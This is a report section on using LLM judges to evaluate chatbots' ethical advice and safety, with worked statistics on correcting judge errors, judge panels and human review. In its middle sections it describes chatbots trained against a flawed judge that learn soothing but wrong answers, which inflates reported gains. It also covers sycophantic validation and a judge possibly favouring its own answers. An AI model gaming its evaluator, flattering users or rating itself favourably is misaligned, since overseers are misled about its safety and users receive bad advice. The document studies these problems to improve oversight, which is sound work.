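*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human judges on individual conversations about ethical problems. A language model played users with the same attitudes as the speakers in 298 dialogues from ProsocialDialog. Each simulated user moved from mild confusion to blaming others, then challenged the chatbot and finally refused to change position. This makes the test harder than the original dialogues, in which a speaker may give in after one reply.

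Five chatbots answered these users, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four qualities. Three trained annotators then used the same instructions to score 70 of the conversations. The table shows the reliability of the annotators' average score and that score's rank correlation with GPT-4o's score.

| Quality | Reliability of three people's average | Correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
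| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's ratings matched people's best on empathy and tone and worst on ethical guidance. Deng and colleagues attribute the low correlation for ethics partly to lower agreement among people, but their own results contradict this, since annotators agreed as much on ethical guidance as on tone. Given the human reliability of 0.69, a perfect judge's ratings would be expected to correlate with people's at about 0.83, far above GPT-4o's 0.34. With a sample of 70 conversations, the difference between ethics and tone could be due to chance, but the larger difference between ethics and empathy probably isn't.

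These results suggest that GPT-4o assesses manner better than substance. The mental-health judges, however, were most consistent on guidance and informativeness, which sound like matters of substance. The two studies use similar names for different things. In the mental-health benchmark, guidance means structure, next steps and practical recommendations, which a judge can often recognise from the form of a reply. To score ethical guidance, a judge has to notice a moral problem, sometimes an unstated one, and decide whether the chatbot handled it well.

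Both results fit the idea that judges are better at recognising visible features than at deciding whether advice is right. Deng and colleagues' engagement scores also fit this idea. Llama 2 wrote the longest replies, averaging about 170 tokens, and often repeated itself, but GPT-4o gave it 7.5 for specificity and engagement. Deng and colleagues think the length made the replies look more detailed than they were. The idea remains a hypothesis because the studies also differ in their judges, raters and use of averages, and most of these judges are at least a generation old.

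A judge of this kind would easily detect that a reply to the question about a colleague's expense claims is calm, sympathetic and divided into steps, but it might miss that the first step, confronting the colleague alone, exposes the user to retaliation.

### Automated graders in safety reports

When developers release a new model, they often publish a safety report that gives the share of test answers that broke their rules. A test can involve thousands of answers, so an LLM judge, which developers call an automated grader, usually counts the violations. Readers need to know how the developer checked the grader, because high overall accuracy is not enough when unsafe answers are rare.

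Suppose a grader catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A developer uses it on 10,000 answers from an old chatbot, of which 100 are unsafe, and 10,000 from a new one, of which 50 are unsafe.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 198 | 199 |
| Reported failure rate | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| True failure rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |

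The grader classifies 98% of the old chatbot's answers correctly, but more than two thirds of its flags are mistakes. The new chatbot gives half as many unsafe answers, yet the share of answers that the grader flags falls by only about a sixth.

If the developer checked the grader on a random sample of 200 answers, the sample would contain about two unsafe ones, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. A useful report would give separate rates for unsafe answers the grader missed and safe answers it flagged, along with the number of answers of each kind that people had labelled. It would also describe those people, because safety ratings in the panels discussed earlier differed partly by the raters' backgrounds.

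### When related models act, teach and judge

A grader's errors do more damage if the developer has already trained the chatbot to satisfy a similar model. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both use a language model's verdicts to train the chatbot. If a related model also grades the final test, the chatbot, the model used to train it and the model used to grade it all come from the same family.

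Suppose a judge rates soothing answers as good advice even when they are wrong. Before training, 50 of a chatbot's 100 answers are sound, 20 are soothing but wrong, and 30 are plainly bad. Training with this judge replaces most of the plainly bad answers with soothing ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 50 | 50 |
| Soothing but wrong | 20 | 44 |
| Plainly bad | 30 | 6 |
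| Approved by a related judge with the same fault | 70 | 94 |
| Approved by a judge that is fooled half as often | 60 | 72 |
| Approved by experts who recognise sound advice | 50 | 50 |

The related judge's scores show a large improvement where the experts see none. This can happen without any model favouring its own text, so a test for self-preference would miss it. A second judge with fewer of the same faults shows a smaller false gain, and the developer would see from the difference between 94 and 72 that something is wrong.

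Defenders of automated evaluation reply that developers can use judges from other companies and write explicit rubrics. Deng and colleagues had used GPT-4o both as their judge and as one of their five chatbots, so they repeated the scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o still had the highest average score. On ethical guidance alone, GPT-4o had scored itself 0.09 points above Llama 2, while Gemini scored Llama 2 slightly higher. The change is too small to demonstrate favouritism, but it shows that neither judge could establish which chatbot gave better ethical guidance.

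ELEPHANT used GPT-4o even more widely, to filter posts, retell stories and label answers, while also testing it as a chatbot. GPT-4o still got the highest, and therefore worst, validation and indirectness scores of all 11 models on posts where Reddit blamed the poster. Asking a judge whether an answer contains a particular behaviour leaves less room for favouritism than asking whether the answer is good.

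An explicit rubric can also separate tone from the verdict. To measure deference, Isley and colleagues told their judge to compare only how much fault each reply assigned and to ignore its style. In the example of the two sisters, a judge with those instructions would group the blunt reply with the kind one and separate them from the reply that never says the user was wrong.

However, a rubric can't correct a mistaken idea of good behaviour. ELEPHANT's annotators and GPT-4o largely agreed on which answers were validating, but their agreement didn't reveal that the label also covered kind criticism. Isley and colleagues exposed the problem by changing a reply's tone while keeping its verdict the same. Developers could test a safety rubric in the same way, and could also keep a reply's warm tone while replacing its sound advice with bad advice.

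## How can human and machine judgements be combined?

Because LLM judges make systematic errors and human ratings are expensive, developers often use both. An LLM judge labels every reply, people label a random sample of them, and the developer uses the sample to correct the judge's overall result.

### Correcting a yes-or-no label

Suppose a judge marks each reply as unethical or acceptable, and people's labels count as the truth. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unethical replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. The flagged replies are a mixture of unethical ones that the judge caught and acceptable ones that it flagged by mistake:

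observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

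If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of replies as unethical, the true rate is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. With a specificity of 0.85, it is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. With a specificity of 0.80, it is zero, because a judge that wrongly flags 20% of acceptable replies would flag 20% even if every reply were acceptable. Sensitivity matters less in this example because fewer replies are unethical than acceptable. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75, with specificity at 0.90, only raises the true rate from 14% to 15%.

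### Uncertainty about the judge

A developer has only estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 replies and flags 2,000, and people label a random 200.

| | People say unethical | People say acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the reply | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 6 | 153 | 159 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 24/30 = 0.80 and the estimated specificity is 153/170 = 0.90. But the margin of error on the specificity is about 4.5 percentage points, so a true value near 0.85 is still plausible. The reported interval has to include this uncertainty. In a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% margin of error is

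1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/a + t² × sens(1 − sens)/u) / (sens + spec − 1)

Here p is the observed rate, t is the corrected rate, n is the number of replies the judge labelled, and a and u are the numbers of acceptable and unethical replies in the human sample. In the example, the margin is 6.3 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Having the judge label more replies would hardly narrow this range, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

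An interval that ignores the judge's errors would be narrow, at 20% plus or minus 0.8 points, but would exclude the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that labelled 1,000 answers, with 200 human labels to correct for its errors. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals also worked on real Chatbot Arena votes, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish similar chatbots.

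The developer could also use only the 200 human labels, which give a rate of 15% with a margin of 4.9 points. This is more precise than the corrected result. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of reply, it must be right at least 85% of the time even when half the replies are unethical. The same condition requires about 91% accuracy when 14% are unethical, and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

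### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same data differently. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe how it applies to LLM judges:

estimate = judge's average over the unlabelled replies + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled sample

In the example, the judge flags 20% of the unlabelled replies. Of the 200 labelled replies, it flags 41 and people flag 30, an average difference of −11/200, or −5.5 percentage points. Adding this to 20% gives an estimate of 14.5%.

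A weak judge can make this estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A later version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the one that uses the judge when the judge's labels correlate more strongly with people's. With the best weights, and enough data to estimate them well, using the judge never makes the result less precise. In the example, each estimate gets roughly half the weight.

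| Method | Estimated rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 20.0% | 0.8 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 14.3% | 6.3 |
| Human labels alone | 15.0% | 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.5% | 4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 14.7% | 3.9 |

The weighted version is as precise as about 320 human labels would be without a judge, so the judge makes each label worth about 1.6. In general, when the judge labels a very large number of replies, each human label is worth up to

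1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. A correlation of 0.5 raises the value of a label by a third, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth about five. Dorner and colleagues report that Chaganty and colleagues tried an equivalent method in 2018 with scores such as BLEU and gained only about 10%. In later studies with language models, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

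### Why the savings rarely exceed a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings. Their proof assumes that people label a uniformly random sample, that the labels are yes-or-no, and that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average). It also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot gives a good answer. Under these assumptions, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's labels is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many replies it labels.

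The limit applies when the chatbot is as good at its task as the judge is at judging its answers. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, and a judge also assesses 900 of the answers correctly. The judge then makes 100 errors, which equals the number of bad answers. The table shows three ways these errors could be divided.

| Bad answers missed | Good answers wrongly flagged | Agreement with people | Value of one human label |
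|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 1.25 |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 1.04 |

The judge agrees with people equally often in every row, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels a judge will save. It is also a poor guide to how far an uncorrected score may be wrong. A judge with 95% agreement could overrate one chatbot by 5 points and underrate another by 5, which could reverse their ranking unless their true scores differ by more than 10 points.

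Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. With yes-or-no labels, the savings stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels increased the savings slightly.

A judge can save more human labels if judging a reply is much easier than writing a good one. If the judge makes half as many errors as the chatbot, the limit rises from two to four. Checking whether a reply breaks a clearly stated rule may be easy enough, but deciding whether a user should report a colleague is probably about as hard for the judge as for the chatbot. Safety tests are also difficult because a chatbot can make so few mistakes on them. If it answers safely 99% of the time, the limit of two applies even to a judge with 98% agreement. With the safety grader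 in the previous section's example, 100 human labels would be as informative as about 140 without it.

### When the chatbot changes

Developers would like to reuse the labelled sample when they release a new version. Suppose the true rate of unethical replies falls to 5% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.80 and 0.90. The judge now flags 13.5% of replies. The sensitivity correction gives the right answer, 5%, but prediction-powered inference with the old sample subtracts the old difference of 5.5 points and gives 8%. Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity correction for this reason.

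But the judge's error rates can change too. Suppose the new version still gives unethical replies 14% of the time but words them more soothingly, so the judge catches only 40% of them. The judge would flag about 14% of all replies, and the old correction would turn this into an estimate of 6%. The developer would then report that the rate of unethical replies had fallen from 14% to 6%, although it had not changed.

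*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) tested corrections that applied the same judge error rates to two real models. On engineering questions with Mistral Large as the judge, this greatly exaggerated the difference between the models. Some uncorrected comparisons were accurate, but only because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel out. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that allows a judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output. The safest approach is to have people label a new sample from every version of a chatbot.

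### Panels of judges

A developer might hope to need fewer human labels by combining several LLM judges. This works well if their errors are independent. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

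*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent can change a study's conclusion. In one test, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is not significant.

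Using models from different developers doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that these errors remained when the model family, prompt style or training seed changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixed panels using the same prompt also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Repeating one judge is worse still. In the same study, the errors in repeated votes from Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes gave little more information than one.

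Some errors shared by machine judges may come from the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a decision model and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly pointed to one answer and the human label departed from it. Items on which every judge disagrees with the label are therefore worth re-examining, since either the label or the criterion may need correcting.

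Letting judges debate has produced larger changes than voting. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairing the small Qwen3-4B with the stronger GLM-5.1 raised the accuracy of the pair's verdicts by 24 points to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate was no better than using the stronger judge. The researchers' program also replaced first verdicts it couldn't read with "A", so some of the apparent gain may come from reading later verdicts correctly. They didn't record which verdicts the program had failed to read.

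### Sending uncertain cases to people

Statistical corrections fix a chatbot's overall rate but don't show which replies the judge got wrong. To find these, a developer can ask people to review replies the judge is unsure about. In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026), the judge splits its decision into steps and gives each step a confidence from 0 to 1. A program multiplies these numbers and sends the reply to a person if the product is below a threshold. For example, confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 multiply to about 0.68, so a threshold of 0.70 would lead to a review.

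Multiplying the judge's confidence in each step treats the steps as independent and penalises longer reasoning. Seven steps with a confidence of 0.95 each give 0.70, even though the judge was fairly sure of every step. The method also depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. A panel has the same weakness if a developer uses disagreement to detect uncertainty, because the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong might never reach a person.

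Dang and colleagues tested their judges on 300 questions about Vietnamese news, each with a reference answer to compare with the chatbot's. Reasoning in up to three steps helped GPT-4o recognise wrong answers (90%, up from 81%) but made it worse at recognising refusals and irrelevant answers (53%, down from 80%). Each group had only about 30 answers, so both changes are uncertain. The results may not apply to personal advice, which has no reference answer.

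Dorner and colleagues warn that reviewing only uncertain cases can also bias the overall result when a judge's tendency to abstain is related to how well the chatbot performs. A developer should therefore have people label a random sample of the confident cases too, and weight the two groups by size. Suppose a judge is confident about 9,000 replies and unsure about 1,000. People label 100 from each group and find 12 unethical replies in the first and 40 in the second. The estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 40% = 14.8%. Pooling the 200 labels without weighting would give 26%.

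### A minimum check before using a judge

Norman and colleagues propose a protocol of five checks for any LLM judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main measure of agreement, alongside raw agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
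5. If agreement between repeats is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The last check would catch Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it would miss a judge like GPT-4o-mini, whose verdict changes in the two directions partly cancel out. Developers should therefore also report how often verdicts change when the answers switch order.

The protocol can reveal an unsuitable judge, but good results don't show that a judge can assess ethical advice. The protocol doesn't require human labels from the developer's own task, and a good score on public benchmarks may not carry over to that task. Kappa also can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the correction formula, because it combines both kinds of error in one number.

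### Keeping disagreement in the result

All these corrections need a human label as a target. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Guerdan and colleagues, whom Norman and colleagues cite, studied how to validate judges under what they call "rating indeterminacy". One way to handle disagreement is to estimate the share of people who object to a reply, rather than whether most do.

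Suppose many people rate 200 replies. For each of 20 replies, 90% of raters object that it is unethical. For each of another 40, 30% object, and nobody objects to the rest. By majority vote, 10% of the replies are unethical, but objections make up (20 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3) / 200 = 15% of all ratings. A judge corrected to match majority labels would report 10%, which leaves out the objections to the 40 disputed replies.

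Prediction-powered inference can estimate the 15% without any change to the formula, because the human score can be a share instead of a yes or no. One randomly chosen rater per reply is enough, since the average of these labels across the sample also estimates the 15%. A developer needs several ratings per reply only to see which replies divide people. To learn whether one group objects much more than others, the developer needs enough raters from that group and a separate estimate for it.

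### What happened in one team

Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks in summer 2025. The three developers were building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching. They first hoped to record real consultations between instructors and teaching experts, but gave up because recording could damage trust and discourage people from taking part. Instead, 18 paid experts answered a simulated instructor in writing and produced more than 130 dialogues. The experts found this repetitive, and one of them could do only two or three dialogues at a time.

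The team also ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria for its LLM judge. The workshops took nine hours of experts' time before anyone had labelled a sample. Some experts struggled to remember that they were assessing the judge's criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording would affect the scores, and most of their changes were small.

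The developers then asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies with the finished criteria, but reading whole conversations and justifying each score proved too tedious. The developers took over, believing that they had learned how the experts would judge. This saved time, but a correction based on developers' labels estimates what developers think of the advice rather than what experts think. Finch and colleagues found that detailed labelling took 15 minutes per conversation. At that rate, 200 conversations would have taken about 50 hours, or nearly three hours for each of the 18 experts.

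The study covers one team at one university, and its lead researcher took part in the team's meetings, so other teams may work differently. Still, it shows that time pressure can easily reduce the human part of a combined method. The developers adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the ratings from experts and developers. After that, those ratings could no longer be used to test the judge independently, so a team that works this way needs a newly labelled sample to estimate the judge's errors.
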